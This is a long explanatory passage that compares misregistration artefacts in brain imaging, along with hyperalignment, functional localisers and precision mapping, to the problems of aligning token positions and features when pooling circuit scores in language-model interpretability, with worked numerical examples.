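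Thacker, whose group had already decided against the method, pointed out that its original version would find no structural differences if registration were perfect, because every brain would match the template exactly. That version therefore relies on a warp that removes broad differences in shape but leaves small local ones, and the choice of warp determines which differences remain to be tested. A later version also records how much the warp stretched or squeezed each region.

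Both sides agreed that random registration errors blur the two groups equally, but that errors that differ between the groups can look like biological differences. Pereira, Xiong and colleagues (2010), in *Registration accuracy for VBM studies varies according to region*, checked this with anatomical landmarks in healthy people and in patients with three kinds of dementia. The error depended on both the region and the disease, and was worst in semantic dementia, which causes severe shrinkage in a limited part of the brain. Scanning more patients would not remove this kind of error, and would make the false difference more statistically significant.

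The problem is more serious when researchers compare one person with a group. Suri, Fleysher and Lipton (2015), in *Subject Based Registration for Individualized Analysis of Diffusion Tensor MRI*, looked for damaged white matter in 20 people with mild head injuries by comparing each with 48 healthy controls. Registration errors average out over the controls but not in the patient's single image. With two standard atlases as templates, they found 90 and 101 abnormal clusters. When they used the patient's own brain as the template, so that only the controls had to be warped, they found 24.

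Most of the 24 clusters also appeared with each atlas. The additional clusters mostly depended on which atlas the researchers used. Between 40% and 51% of the voxels in the atlas-based clusters came from grey matter or fluid that registration had put where the atlas has white matter. Changing the template is therefore an easy way to check for false differences. By analogy, a similar check for circuits might be to compare an unusual prompt with the others under a second scheme for matching tokens.

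### Shifts that look like changes in connectivity

Misalignment can also create false differences in functional connectivity, which is the correlation over time between the signals of two brain regions. Take two areas, A and B, whose signals have equal variance and are completely unrelated. In one person, 80% of the signal in the template's region A comes from A and 20% comes from B. The correlation between that region and B is then

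0.2 / √(0.8² + 0.2²) ≈ 0.24

In a second person whose areas lie further from the template, the mixture is 60% and 40%, and the correlation is about 0.55. The second person appears to have much stronger connectivity between A and B, although the true connectivity is zero in both.

Bijsterbosch, Woolrich and colleagues (2018), in *The relationship between spatial configuration and functional connectivity of brain regions*, estimated how much this matters. They took resting scans of 819 people from the Human Connectome Project, a large American imaging study, and separated each person's data into maps of where networks lay, the strength of each network's activity, and the correlations between networks. They then built artificial data in which each person kept their own maps but had the group's average strengths and correlations. Any difference in connectivity between people in the artificial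 data had to come from the layout of their networks.

Ordinary connectivity analyses of the artificial data recovered up to 62% of the variance between people in the original connectivity estimates, depending on how the researchers divided the brain into regions. For a common division into 200 components, the figure was 29%. Differences in the strength of activity alone explained less than 2.5%. The original scans had already been aligned with feature-based surface registration, so even a very good alignment left enough variation in layout to have a large effect on the connectivity estimates.

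Bijsterbosch and colleagues also tested whether connectivity could predict people's behaviour and lifestyle after they removed everything that the network maps explained. Connectivity was no longer a significant predictor, but the maps still were after everything that connectivity explained was removed from them. This evidence is limited because the method can detect only fairly strong relationships, and real differences in connectivity could overlap with differences in layout. A follow-up, *The relationship between spatial configuration and functional connectivity of brain regions revisited* by Bijsterbosch, Beckmann and colleagues (2019), traced the effect of layout to places where networks overlap.

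Circuit researchers could make a similar mistake if they averaged edge scores by token position. If the relevant word is at a different position in one group of prompts, an edge could score lower for that group, and the researchers might conclude that the model relies on the edge less.

### Matching responses instead of places

All these registration methods align each brain area to the same place on a template. Hyperalignment instead matches patterns of response. *A common, high-dimensional model of the representational space in human ventral temporal cortex* (Haxby, Guntupalli and colleagues, 2011) introduced the method and applied it to this region, which is involved in recognising objects and faces.

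Everyone in the study watches the same film. At each moment, the activity in a person's voxels forms a pattern, which is a point in a space with one dimension per voxel. Person i's data make up a matrix Bᵢ, with a row for each moment and a column for each voxel. Hyperalignment looks for a rotation Rᵢ for each person that minimises

Σ ‖BᵢRᵢ − M‖

where M is the average of all the rotated matrices. The algorithm begins with one person's data as the reference, rotates the second person's data to match it, averages the two and continues through the group. It then aligns everyone again to the resulting average. The columns of the rotated data no longer stand for places. Each is a weighted mixture of a person's voxels.

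In a simple example with two voxels, one person's first voxel responds only to faces and the second only to houses, so the patterns are (1, 0) for faces and (0, 1) for houses. In another person, the voxels are the other way round. Averaging by location gives (0.5, 0.5) for both faces and houses, which erases the difference between them. If hyperalignment first swaps the second person's voxels, the two people's patterns match exactly and the average keeps the difference.

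Haxby and colleagues tested hyperalignment on real data by training a classifier on other people's brain responses to identify what a person was seeing. It was far more accurate than with anatomical alignment, and as accurate as classifiers trained on the person's own data. A later review, *Hyperalignment* by Haxby, Guntupalli and colleagues (2020), reports results for small regions across the whole cortex. Classifiers used responses from these regions to pick out a short film segment from more than a thousand candidates. Mean accuracy rose from 1.0% with anatomical alignment to 13.7% with hyperalignment, compared with under 0.1% for guessing.

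A method this flexible can force a match. If one person's pattern is (3, 4) and another's is (5, 0), both have length 5, so some rotation will turn one exactly into the other, whatever the people were seeing. The good fit isn't evidence that their brains have anything in common. A second pattern makes the test harder, because a rotation can't change the angle between two patterns. If the responses to faces and houses are at right angles in one person and at 45 degrees in the other, no rotation will match both. Each further pattern adds more angles and distances that have to match.

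For this reason, hyperalignment needs a long and varied recording. Rotations fitted to a small set of stimuli may work within that experiment but carry over poorly to others. The main safeguard is to test the alignment on data not used to fit it. Haxby and colleagues report that rotations fitted to a film also improved classification of responses to still images of faces, objects and animals in other experiments. A forced match would be very unlikely to pass that test. *Behaviorally-relevant features of observed actions dominate cortical representational geometry in natural vision* likewise fitted the alignment to about an hour of *Raiders of the Lost Ark* and applied it to responses from a separate experiment.

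Passing the test shows that people's responses are related to one another in similar ways, but not that their brains produce those responses by the same steps. Someone who aligned circuits by their activations would face the same limit and would also need to check the match on new prompts.

### Brains that no warp can align

Even a perfect registration algorithm could not correct some differences between brains. Area 55b, a small part of the frontal lobe that responds strongly when people listen to stories, normally lies between two areas involved in eye movements. Glasser and colleagues found this arrangement in the left hemisphere of 89% of 210 people. In nine people (4%), area 55b was shifted upwards. In another twelve (6%), the two eye-movement areas joined in the middle and split area 55b into two pieces.

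Registration stretches and squeezes the cortex without tearing it, so connected regions stay connected and each area keeps the same neighbours. It can change the size and shape of area 55b, but it can't join two separate pieces when another area lies between them. It also can't move a shifted area back to its usual place without dragging the surrounding areas along. The group map will therefore mix area 55b with other areas at some locations, however many people the study includes.

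Researchers can avoid this problem by not requiring neighbouring points to stay neighbours after alignment. Hyperalignment mixes voxels freely within a small region. Glasser and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise each area from its features, and it detected 96.6% of the areas in new people, including cases where area 55b was split or shifted. Researchers can also use a functional localiser, a short scan task that finds a region separately in each person.

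Glasser and colleagues still needed good registration to discover the unusual arrangements. With poor alignment, a split area in one person would have looked like another registration error. After aligning the typical brains closely, they could tell that some of the remaining mismatches were real, and the same arrangements appeared again when they rescanned people. If circuits are similar in this respect, researchers should match the roles of tokens across prompts before concluding that a model handles two prompts differently.

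## Aligning inputs before pooling their circuits

Most pooled scores are summed over tokens as well as averaged over prompts. Summing an edge's scores across all token positions treats "Mary", the comma and the final "to" as interchangeable. Haklay and colleagues argue that this distorts pooled circuits, and that pooling works better when each score belongs to a position with the same meaning in every prompt. Researchers who build circuits from features can also align prompts by matching features, because a feature keeps its identity across prompts.

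### What adding up positions hides

An edge's scores can cancel when summed across positions, just as they can across prompts. An edge that scores +3 at the indirect object and −3 at the repeated subject has a total of 0. Summing can also overestimate an edge's importance. An edge that scores 0.5 at each of the 14 positions in the prompt about Mary, John and the apple has a total of 7, so it ranks above an edge that scores 5 at the final token and 0 everywhere else.

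Haklay and colleagues measured both errors on IOI in GPT-2 small. To measure cancellation, they ranked the edges twice using edge attribution patching. For one ranking, they summed absolute scores over positions and prompts, so nothing could cancel. For the other, they summed signed scores within each prompt before taking the absolute value. The two lists of the top 1% of edges differed by 17.1%. Lists made with a single method on different subsets of the data differed by only 3.9%, so sampling variation explains little of the gap. For the top 10% of edges, the differences were 12.1% between methods and 2.3% between subsets.

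A test for overestimation compared the ranking of edges by absolute scores with a ranking that used only each edge's largest absolute score in each prompt. The top 1% of edges in the two rankings differed by 17.5%, compared with 3.6% in the control.

These tests show that treating positions differently changes the ranking of edges, but they don't show which ranking is right. An edge with a modest effect at ten positions may matter more than an edge with a large effect at only one.

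The size of the problem probably depends on the task. Bayat Makou and colleagues scored edges position by position in five models on prompts that repeat a sequence of tokens. Between 64% and 74% of the total attribution was at the position where the model makes its prediction, so less was left at other positions to cancel it. Image models have many more positions. In *DifFRACT*, Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov (2026) traced features in a model that divides a picture into 1,024 patches. They add up each feature's contributions over all the patches to keep the graph readable, and acknowledge that this can hide cancellation. They also keep a map of where each feature was active.

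### Scoring edges between positions

Ordinary edge attribution patching scores only edges between components at the same position. But attention heads carry information from one position to another, and much of the IOI mechanism consists of such transfers. Haklay and colleagues extended the method to edges between positions and called the result position-aware edge attribution patching (PEAP).

A head at position t uses a query from position t, and keys and values from t and earlier positions. PEAP gives each of these its own edge. To score an edge, it replaces one query, key or value with its counterfactual version and recomputes the head's output. It then multiplies the change in that output by the gradient, as ordinary attribution patching does. The recomputation includes any change in where the head attends, so PEAP estimates only the effect of the head's output on the final logits.

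Suppose a name mover head at the final token gives "Mary" 90% of its attention. Replacing the value at "Mary" changes most of what the head copies. Replacing the query at the final token leaves the values intact but may shift the head's attention to "John". The value edge therefore shows what the head copies, and the query edge shows how much the information at the final token affects where the head attends.

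Separating positions makes the graph much larger. On IOI prompts with the indirect object first, GPT-2 small has about 593,000 edges on average, some 18 times as many as without the separation. The circuits, however, can be much smaller. On Greater-Than, Haklay and colleagues found position-aware circuits with 500 prompts and tested them on another 500. These circuits were about as faithful as ordinary ones with orders of magnitude more edges. Ordinary circuits need more edges partly because they must include an edge at every position or at none.

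### Matching positions with a schema

Greater-Than prompts are easy to align because they all have the same number of tokens and each position has the same meaning in every prompt. IOI sentences vary more, and Wang and colleagues matched only five tokens by role. A schema extends this matching to the whole prompt. It is an ordered list of roles, each covering a span of one or more neighbouring tokens, and every token belongs to exactly one span.

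The schema defines an abstract graph in which each span counts as a single position. An edge e in this graph stands for all the token-level edges that run between the same components and the same two spans. Its pooled score is

g(e) = (1/N) Σₓ Σ gₓ(e′)

The inner sum runs over the token-level edges e′ that e stands for in prompt x, and the outer sum runs over the N prompts. Haklay and colleagues then build a circuit from the abstract edges, working backwards from the output much as Hanna and colleagues do.

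A model can't run an abstract graph, so testing an abstract circuit requires translating it back into token-level edges. For each prompt, the test keeps every token-level edge that belongs to an abstract edge in the circuit and ablates the rest. The same abstract circuit may contain more token-level edges on a long prompt than on a short one, so its reported size is an average over prompts.

Schemas reduce cancellation but do not eliminate it. If one token in a span scores +0.3 and its neighbour scores −0.3, the span scores 0. The formula also averages signed scores over prompts, so scores from different prompts can still cancel.

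### A worked example

Prompt A is the familiar "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to". Prompt B is "When Alice and Tom went to the railway station, Tom gave a book to". If each word and comma is one token, A has 14 tokens and B has 15. Haklay and colleagues' schema for this name order divides them as follows:

| Role | Prompt A | Prompt B |
|---|---|---|
| Opening word | 1: When | 1: When |
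| Indirect object | 2: Mary | 2: Alice |
| Conjunction | 3: and | 3: and |
| First mention of the subject | 4: John | 4: Tom |
| Next word | 5: went | 5: went |
| First action | 6–9: to the store, | 6–10: to the railway station, |
| Repeated subject | 10: John | 11: Tom |
| Second action | 11–13: gave an apple | 12–14: gave a book |
| Final token | 14: to | 15: to |

Suppose a head detects repeated names by moving information from the first mention of the subject to the second. Its value edge from position 4 to position 10 scores 0.8 on prompt A, and its value edge from position 4 to position 11 scores 0.6 on prompt B. Its other value edges score 0. The schema treats the two nonzero edges as one, with a pooled score of 0.7.

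Averaging by raw position would produce two weaker edges, one from position 4 to 10 with a score of 0.4 and one from position 4 to 11 with a score of 0.3. A cutoff of 0.5 would remove both from the circuit, even though the head does the same job on each prompt.

Now suppose prompt B begins "When Tom and Alice" but we keep the same schema. The schema puts the indirect object first, so it wrongly labels Tom as the indirect object and Alice as the subject. The labels are in the right order and cover every token, so they would pass an automatic check. The head now moves information from position 2 to position 11, and the schema records this as an edge from the indirect object to the repeated subject. After pooling, the true edge has a score of 0.4 and this false edge has a score of 0.3.

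The result depends on the cutoff. At 0.5 the circuit loses the mechanism. At 0.35 it keeps only the true edge, which translates back to prompt B as the edge from Alice to the second Tom. Running that circuit on prompt B ablates the edge the model needs, so faithfulness falls and exposes the mistake. At 0.25 the circuit keeps both edges and works on both prompts, but it seems to show the head reading the indirect object, which the head does on neither prompt.

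Rare labeling mistakes distort the average less. If every correct score is 0.7 and one prompt in ten has the wrong labels, the true edge averages 0.63 and the false one 0.07.

Haklay and colleagues avoided this problem in IOI by writing a separate schema for each name order and treating the prompts as two datasets. They needed two schemas because their method requires the spans to come in the same order on every prompt. A single schema could cover both orders only by putting the indirect object and the first mention of the subject in the same span, which would mix their scores.

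### Automatic and human schemas

Writing a schema by hand takes time and some knowledge of how the model does the task, so Haklay and colleagues had the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet write and apply schemas. It drafted three schemas, each from a different group of five prompts, and combined them into one. A program then checked that the labels came in the right order and covered every token.

In one version, Claude also received a mask that marked the tokens with the most influence on the model under study. The researchers measured influence by multiplying each token's embedding by its gradient. Claude had to give a token role its own span if the mask marked that role on many prompts.

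On Greater-Than, the mask led Claude to separate the first two digits of the starting year from the last two, as the human schema did, instead of putting all four in one span. This split suits the task, because the model has to compare the last two digits with the ones it is about to produce. The schema made without the mask gave less faithful circuits at small sizes but did better at larger ones.

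Circuits from the masked schemas were about as faithful as those from human schemas on Greater-Than and IOI. On IOI in Llama 3 8B, they were slightly better in the main run, but repeated runs showed no significant difference. The human schema did better on WinoBias, a test of gender bias in which the model must decide, for example, whether "she" refers to a doctor or a nurse. Over three runs, its circuits generally reached a given level of faithfulness with fewer edges.

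These results make automatic schemas a reasonable starting point for similar tasks. However, the main results come from the run, out of three, with the most usable labels, and the share of usable labels varied between runs, from 48% to 92% in one case. A person who applied the same schemas agreed with 82% to 100% of Claude's labels, depending on the task and model. The researchers kept the incorrect labels because they had no automatic way to find them. All the prompts came from templates, so the results are weak evidence about ordinary text.

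### Features as shared coordinates

Features let researchers align inputs by what the model represents, wherever it occurs in the prompt, rather than by position as a schema does. If two graphs use the same trained dictionary, feature 500 is the same feature in both, so researchers can compare its scores without matching tokens. They also don't have to fit a new alignment for each input, whereas hyperalignment fits one for each person.

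In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) built their graphs from the features of a cross-layer transcoder, a network trained to reproduce the outputs of a model's MLP blocks using only a few active features at a time. Each feature reads from the residual stream at one layer and can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. The largest transcoder for their 18-layer test model had 10 million features. When it replaced the MLP blocks, the model's top prediction stayed the same on about half of a set of test prompts.

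To study one prompt, Ameisen and colleagues add the transcoder's errors back in and hold the attention patterns fixed, so that the output matches the original model exactly. They then draw an attribution graph, whose nodes are the active features, the input tokens, the errors and the possible outputs. The edge from feature s to feature t has the weight

A = aₛ · w

where aₛ is how active s is and w is the strength of the connection from s to t on that prompt. The weights of all the edges into a feature add up to its input, apart from constant terms. Pruning usually removes about nine tenths of the nodes while reducing the behaviour explained by 20%.

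Fixing the attention patterns leaves a large gap in the graph. On a prompt that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later ends with "Aunt", the graph shows that the model predicts "Sally" because "Sally" appeared earlier, but not why the model attended to that word. A graph of IOI would probably have the same gap, since the central step in that task is steering the name movers' attention away from the subject. PEAP covers this step with its query and key edges.

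### Grouping features into supernodes

Features can also be too specific to use for aligning prompts. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and looked for a feature that was active on all of them, but found none. Different features may play the same role on different prompts, so someone who compared the twelve graphs feature by feature could wrongly conclude that the model reaches the word in unrelated ways.

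Ameisen and colleagues group features with similar roles into supernodes. On a prompt about the "National Digital Analytics Group", three features respond to "digital" in different contexts. Only the word's first letter matters for completing the acronym, so the researchers treat the three as one unit. They choose the groups by hand and acknowledge that the grouping is somewhat subjective. None of the automatic methods they tried covered all the groupings they needed.

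Birardi and Paulo (2026), in *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, group features by their responses to several related prompts. For example, they classify one feature as promoting the word "capital". In "The capital of the state containing Dallas is", this feature is most active on "is", which could also mean that it detects the word "is". On other prompts, however, it peaks on "is", "the" or "as", always just before "capital". Fixed rules assign each feature a role and a name, and features that share both form a supernode.

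They tested the groups by trying to change the model's answer from another state's capital to Austin. They suppressed the supernodes for the original state and amplified those for Texas. This worked for 40 of the 49 other states, compared with 38 when they used human-made supernodes for Texas and none with random features. Amplifying the most influential features instead worked for at most 6. The comparison with human-made groups is limited because those existed only for the Texas prompt, so both conditions used automatic groups for the other states. The method switched the answer in 78% of cases for authors of books, but only 19% for painters' first names.

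### Pooling feature scores with a power mean

In *Circuit-Diff*, Friedman and Song (2026) combine feature scores from several phrasings of one fact. They edit a model's weights so that it gives a different answer, such as Rome instead of Paris for the location of the Eiffel Tower, and compare the attribution graphs from before and after the edit. A feature scores highly if both its activity and its influence on the answer change a lot.

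The same word may stand in different places in different phrasings, so Friedman and Song add up each feature's scores over positions. These scores are never negative and can't cancel, but a feature with small changes at many positions can still come out ahead of one with a single large change. They divide the total by the median for that phrasing, so that phrasings with generally large scores don't dominate. They also discard any feature whose activity rises on some phrasings and falls on others. They pool the remaining scores with a power mean:

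pooled score = ((1/m) Σ Φᵖ)^(1/p)

Φ is the feature's score on one phrasing, m is the number of phrasings, and p is an exponent. An exponent of 1 gives the ordinary mean. Friedman and Song use 1/2 to find features that recur across phrasings and 2 to find those that change strongly on any one of them. With four phrasings, the choice can reverse a ranking:

| Feature | Scores on four phrasings | p = 1/2 | p = 1 | p = 2 |
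|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 3, 3, 3, 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| b | 8, 0, 0, 0 | 0.5 | 2 | 4 |

For feature b, the lower exponent gives (√8/4)² = 0.5 and the higher one gives √(64/4) = 4. Both values are valid. Feature a is more likely to be part of a shared mechanism, and feature b may matter only for one wording.

Friedman and Song released this tool without evaluating it, so there is no evidence yet that either exponent finds features with larger effects. They also found that one feature ranked near the top of the list for 12 of 25 edits of different facts, though it had no clear connection to those facts. They suspect that it reflects the editing method, so a score that ranks recurring features higher could also favor a side effect of the procedure.

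### Weights that don't depend on the prompt

Ameisen and colleagues also tried to describe the connections between features without choosing a prompt at all. Part of each connection runs straight through the residual stream, and its strength depends only on the transcoder's weights. For features s and t, this virtual weight is

V = (sum of the vectors s writes before t reads) · (the vector t reads with)

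A table of such weights would describe the circuit globally, without averaging over inputs. It would omit connections through attention heads, because these depend on where the heads attend.

The main difficulty is interference. Millions of features share the same residual stream, so their vectors overlap and almost every pair has a nonzero virtual weight. Two features may have a large virtual weight but never be active together, in which case the connection has no effect. Ameisen and colleagues found that many of the strongest connections of a feature that promotes names of games had no clear relation to games. In a sample of about 150 million tokens, many pairs of features with extremely large positive weights were never active together.

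Restricting the inputs removes much of this interference. Ameisen and colleagues ran Claude 3.5 Haiku on all 10,000 additions of two numbers from 0 to 99 and kept only features that were active on at least 10 of them. Most of the remaining connections made sense. For example, a feature that detects a number ending in 6 plus one ending in 9 feeds features for sums ending in 5.

For general text, they correct the virtual weights using co-activation statistics, which record how active two features are together. The correction, called target-weighted expected residual attribution (TWERA), is

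TWERA = V · E[aₛaₜ] / E[aₜ]

where aₛ and aₜ are the activations of the source and target features and E is the average over a dataset. Suppose a target is active on two inputs, at strengths 1 and 3, and three sources connect to it:

| Source | Virtual weight | Activation on the two inputs | TWERA |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 5 | 0, 0 | 0 |
| b | 1 | 2, 2 | 2 |
| c | 0.1 | 30, 30 | 3 |

The correction rightly removes source a, which has no effect on these inputs. But source c, which has the smallest virtual weight, now ranks first because it is so active. Ameisen and colleagues also found that many extremely small virtual weights became strong connections, so the correction does more than filter out interference. It also handles inhibition badly, because if a source reliably keeps the target inactive, the two are never active together and TWERA is 0, however important the connection is.

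*Circuit Insights* (2025) points out that the corrected weights depend on the dataset used for the co-activations, so the choice of inputs still affects the result. A simpler version of the correction multiplies each virtual weight by the source's average activation, counting that activation as 0 wherever the target is inactive. Ameisen and colleagues compare this to averaging the attribution graphs of many tokens, which makes it another pooled score.

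### Do these methods impose the researcher's roles?

A researcher who labels a token "indirect object" assumes that the model treats indirect objects alike. When Claude wrote a schema for indirect object identification (IOI) prompts with the subject first, it called the names "First Person" and "Second Person". If all the prompts have the same name order, these labels refer to the same tokens as "subject" and "indirect object". If the order varies, they can refer to different tokens, so the researcher has to decide whether to match names by position or by grammatical role. The pooled circuit will then describe the model in terms of whichever they chose.

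Researchers can partly test the choice of schema. If a schema groups tokens that the model treats differently, its circuits should need more edges to be equally faithful. This happened at small circuit sizes when Claude put the whole year in one span. The mask also makes the choice of spans depend partly on the model's gradients. However, measuring faithfulness is better for detecting an overly coarse schema than a false edge, because a circuit that contains both the true edge and a false one can still work. Haklay and colleagues acknowledge that there is no gold standard for schemas.

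Because spans must keep the same order, researchers have to pool the two name orders separately before they know whether the model handles them differently. If they then find two circuits, they still have to show that these differ more than circuits found on two random halves of one dataset would.

Features depend less on the researcher's ideas about a task, but a dictionary trained differently would divide the model's activity differently. Some evidence suggests that the divisions aren't arbitrary. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) found that most of the transcoders it examined had a distinct group of features that each closely match a single MLP neuron, so part of the shared frame comes from the model itself. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) found that a core of features recurs across prompts while the rest of each graph varies. Supernodes again depend on the researcher's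 judgement, which is why tests such as Birardi and Paulo's swaps matter.

### Which alignment errors occur in circuits

Of the four artefacts that misregistration causes in brain images, hidden effects and blurring have the closest counterparts in circuit experiments. Effects are hidden when cancellation lowers an edge's rank, and blurred because an ordinary circuit has to include each edge at every position, even if it matters at only one. Small position-aware circuits are more faithful, which suggests that both errors matter in practice. But these experiments compared circuits that use positions with circuits that ignore them, and did not measure the effect of matching positions wrongly.

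The other two artefacts are so far expected only by analogy. If a schema gives different tokens the same role, the pooled circuit could merge two mechanisms into one, as in the example with Tom and Alice. Haklay and colleagues kept the name orders apart to prevent such mixing, so they did not measure its effect. Poor matching could also create a false difference between two groups of prompts. Bayat Makou and colleagues compared groups of prompts and found only small differences in where shared edges had their effects, but they could not tell how much of the overall difference between circuits came from positions.

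To measure how labeling errors affect the pooled circuit, a researcher could take prompts with known roles, mislabel 5%, 10% and 20% of them, and pool the scores again each time. This would take little compute because the token-level scores would stay the same, so the model would need to run again only to test the new circuits. Any edge that appeared or vanished would be due to the labels alone.

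## The case for analysing each brain separately

Area 55b is shifted or split in about one person in ten, and no registration method can correct this. Many neuroscientists, including Nancy Kanwisher, Rebecca Saxe and Evelina Fedorenko, argue that researchers should locate such regions in each person by their function and measure them there before comparing people.

In *Divide and conquer*, Saxe, Brett and Kanwisher (2006) compare locating a brain region with measuring the Gulf Stream. The point where the current leaves the American coast can move by a hundred kilometres, so oceanographers locate it by water temperature before taking samples. Their main example is the fusiform face area, a patch on the underside of the temporal lobe that responds more to faces than to objects. Researchers measured a stronger response to faces when they located the area separately in each person than when they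 took its position from a group map. According to EvLab's *What are the advantages of functional localizers over traditional group-averaging methods?*, a page from Fedorenko's laboratory, group analyses often miss this area even though every individual has it.

### How a localiser works

A functional localiser contrasts two conditions. To find the face area, a researcher shows someone faces and objects, and subtracts each voxel's response to objects from its response to faces. The person's face area is the connected set of voxels in the expected part of the brain where the difference exceeds a preset threshold. The researcher then averages those voxels' responses in the main experiment, which gives one number per person for each condition. The group statistics use these numbers, so the study still averages over people, but it combines regions with the same function instead of voxels with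 the same coordinates.

Saxe and colleagues illustrate this with a 1998 study by Epstein and Kanwisher. In the first experiment, a region called the parahippocampal place area responded more to scenes, including furnished rooms, than to faces or single objects. The rooms might have activated it because of their layout or because they contained many objects. Epstein and Kanwisher used this experiment to identify the region's voxels, then ran a second one with furnished rooms, the same rooms emptied, and the furniture rearranged at random. The region responded very strongly to the empty rooms, no differently than to the furnished ones, so layout alone seemed to explain the response.

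The second experiment's use of new data matters. Suppose a researcher measures 100 voxels that don't respond to anything, and the noise has a standard deviation of 1. The highest value will be about 2.5 on average, which looks like a large effect. If the researcher measures that voxel again, the expected value is 0. Saxe and colleagues use the term "voxel-sniffing" for picking the voxel that best shows an effect and then presenting its response as evidence for that effect.

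Several patches may pass the threshold in one person, and researchers used to decide by eye which one was the region they wanted. Fedorenko, Hsieh and colleagues (2010), in *New Method for fMRI Investigations of Language*, introduced a more systematic procedure, now called the group-constrained subject-specific method. As EvLab's *How do functional localizers work?* describes, researchers threshold each person's map for a contrast, such as reading sentences minus reading nonwords, then overlay the maps in a common space to show how many people have an effect at each voxel. An algorithm divides this overlap map into parcels that follow its peaks and valleys. Within each parcel, researchers use each person's localiser data to select that person's voxels, then measure the responses of those voxels in separate data.

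The method still needs registration, but only enough to put a region somewhere inside its parcel. It can also return a region in someone who doesn't have one. If the rule is to take the 10% of voxels in the parcel with the largest effect, it will select voxels even when the parcel contains only noise. This error would be visible in the separate data, where the selected voxels would show no effect on average.

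### What is gained in sensitivity and resolution

Nieto-Castañón and Fedorenko (2012), in *Subject-specific functional localizers increase sensitivity and functional resolution of multi-subject analyses*, quantified how variation in the location of regions affects a group study's sensitivity (its ability to detect a response that exists) and functional resolution (its ability to tell apart neighbouring regions that do different things). They found that localisers usually did better than traditional group analysis on both, even when each analysis used the same total amount of data, so the advantage was not simply due to extra scanning.

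Averaging across people reduces resolution more than it reduces the measured response. Suppose a language area responds only to sentences and its neighbour responds only to a memory task, both with a strength of 1. At one template location, a share p of people have the language area and the rest have its neighbour. The average response there is p to sentences and 1 − p to the memory task, a difference of 2p − 1. If p is 0.7, the response to sentences falls by 30%, but the difference between the tasks falls by 60%. Averaging therefore weakens the evidence that the area is specialised for language more than the evidence that it responds to sentences.

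The loss in sensitivity from setting data aside can be calculated in the same way. Suppose the noise comes entirely from measurement and the localiser finds the area perfectly. If half the data is used to find the area, only half is left to test it, which raises the noise by a factor of √2 and lowers the expected t statistic to 71% of its full value. If misalignment lowers the mean response to a share p of its full value, the localiser has the higher expected t statistic when p is below about 0.71. Researchers can recover most of the loss by swapping the two halves and averaging the results. Nieto-Castañón and Fedorenko point out that their analyses work on existing datasets without a localiser task, as long as each person completed several runs.

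Better registration therefore also weakens the case for localisers. The best surface method brought the mean peak overlap to 0.94, well above the break-even point in this example. Before that method existed, Saxe and colleagues reported that surface methods hardly improved on ordinary coordinates for regions that respond to categories such as faces.

### The dispute over localisers

Friston, Rotshtein and colleagues (2006) argued in *A critique of functional localisers* that localiser scans can be unnecessary and sometimes give a biased picture of functional anatomy. *Divide and conquer* replied to this paper, and Friston and Henson (2006) answered that reply in *Commentary on: Divide and conquer*. They agreed that a function's location can vary between people, and that researchers may analyse each brain without warping it to a template. They objected to running a separate localiser scan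 and to averaging all the voxels it selects.

Friston and Henson would build the localiser into the main experiment. Suppose people see faces and objects, and either attend to them or ignore them. A researcher can choose voxels by comparing faces with objects, then test them by comparing attended with ignored pictures. If the noise is the same in all four conditions, errors in one comparison are unrelated to errors in the other, so the choice of voxels doesn't bias the test. The researcher can also use all the data for both comparisons.

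Saxe and colleagues replied that the size of the face effect would still be biased, because researchers would use the same data to select the voxels and to measure their preference for faces. Friston and Henson answered that nobody would test an effect in voxels selected for showing it. Their design works well for a question about attention, but it would have biased the study of rooms. If Epstein and Kanwisher had chosen voxels for their strong response to furnished rooms and measured that response in the same data, they would have exaggerated it, and the response to empty rooms might have seemed weaker by comparison.

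The two sides also disagreed about statistical power. A whole-brain analysis tests tens of thousands of voxels, so it needs a severe correction for false positives. Saxe and colleagues cite a database in which 49% of 1,705 articles reported only uncorrected results. They argue that testing a handful of regions avoids the problem. In their example, a region that responds to pictures of bodies responded slightly more to body parts seen from another person's viewpoint than from one's own. A whole-brain analysis of twelve people did not detect the difference, but laboratories in Wales and the United States both found it with localisers. Friston and Henson called the general claim about power "nonsense", because a voxel-by-voxel analysis restricted to the same small volume needs the same mild correction. They are right that the gain comes from the smaller search area, although a localiser is one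 good way to choose that area.

A more basic objection, from Friston and Henson, is that an average over a region gives an unbiased estimate of its response only if the region responds uniformly. Saxe and colleagues agreed that regions may have finer structure and said researchers should test for it. They cited work showing that patterns of activity within the face area could distinguish faces from other things but not bottles from shoes.

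Friston and Henson's most important point for circuits is about degeneracy, the ability of different structures to perform the same function. Some people might use one region for a task while others use an anatomically distinct one. A researcher who defines the region by its function would give both the same name and might miss a difference that individual maps would reveal. Localisers match functions across people partly by ignoring their location, which makes them a poor choice for studying how the brain is organised.

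They also warned that a region's preference can depend on the task, so a localiser that compares faces with objects during a memory test may pick out different regions from those that matter in the main experiment. *Consistency and variability in functional localisers* (Duncan, Pattamadilok and colleagues, 2009) reports that the selected voxels can also shift between scans of the same person, which reduces sensitivity and biases the results.

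Imaging researchers still use regions defined by localisers, which Friston and Henson suspected would disappear within years. In *The early origins and the growing popularity of the individual-subject analytic approach*, Fedorenko (2021) reports that analyses of individual brains are increasingly replacing group analyses. She is a leading advocate of the approach, but much of the recent growth has come from researchers who map whole brains without choosing a function in advance.

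### Precision mapping

In precision mapping, researchers scan a few people for many hours each. The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, traces the current wave of this work to Russell Poldrack, who scanned his own brain more than 100 times over 18 months, starting in September 2012. When Timothy Laumann analysed the scans, one area looked completely different from the group map. His adviser told him to rerun the analysis, and Laumann needed months to convince him that the difference was real. The resulting paper, *Functional System and Areal Organization of a Highly Sampled Individual Human Brain* (2015), showed that the areas mapped from Poldrack's resting scans corresponded with his brain activity during tasks.

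*Precision Functional Mapping of Individual Human Brains* (Gordon et al., 2017) extended the approach to ten adults, each scanned for five hours at rest and six hours during tasks. Gordon and Nelson (2021) recall that they had earlier distrusted maps of individual brains, which looked "noisy and strange", and had worked with group averages instead. With this much data per person, they could no longer dismiss the unusual features as noise. Researchers who had only a short scan of each person could reasonably have made the same mistake, because telling a real peculiarity from a measurement error requires repeated measurements.

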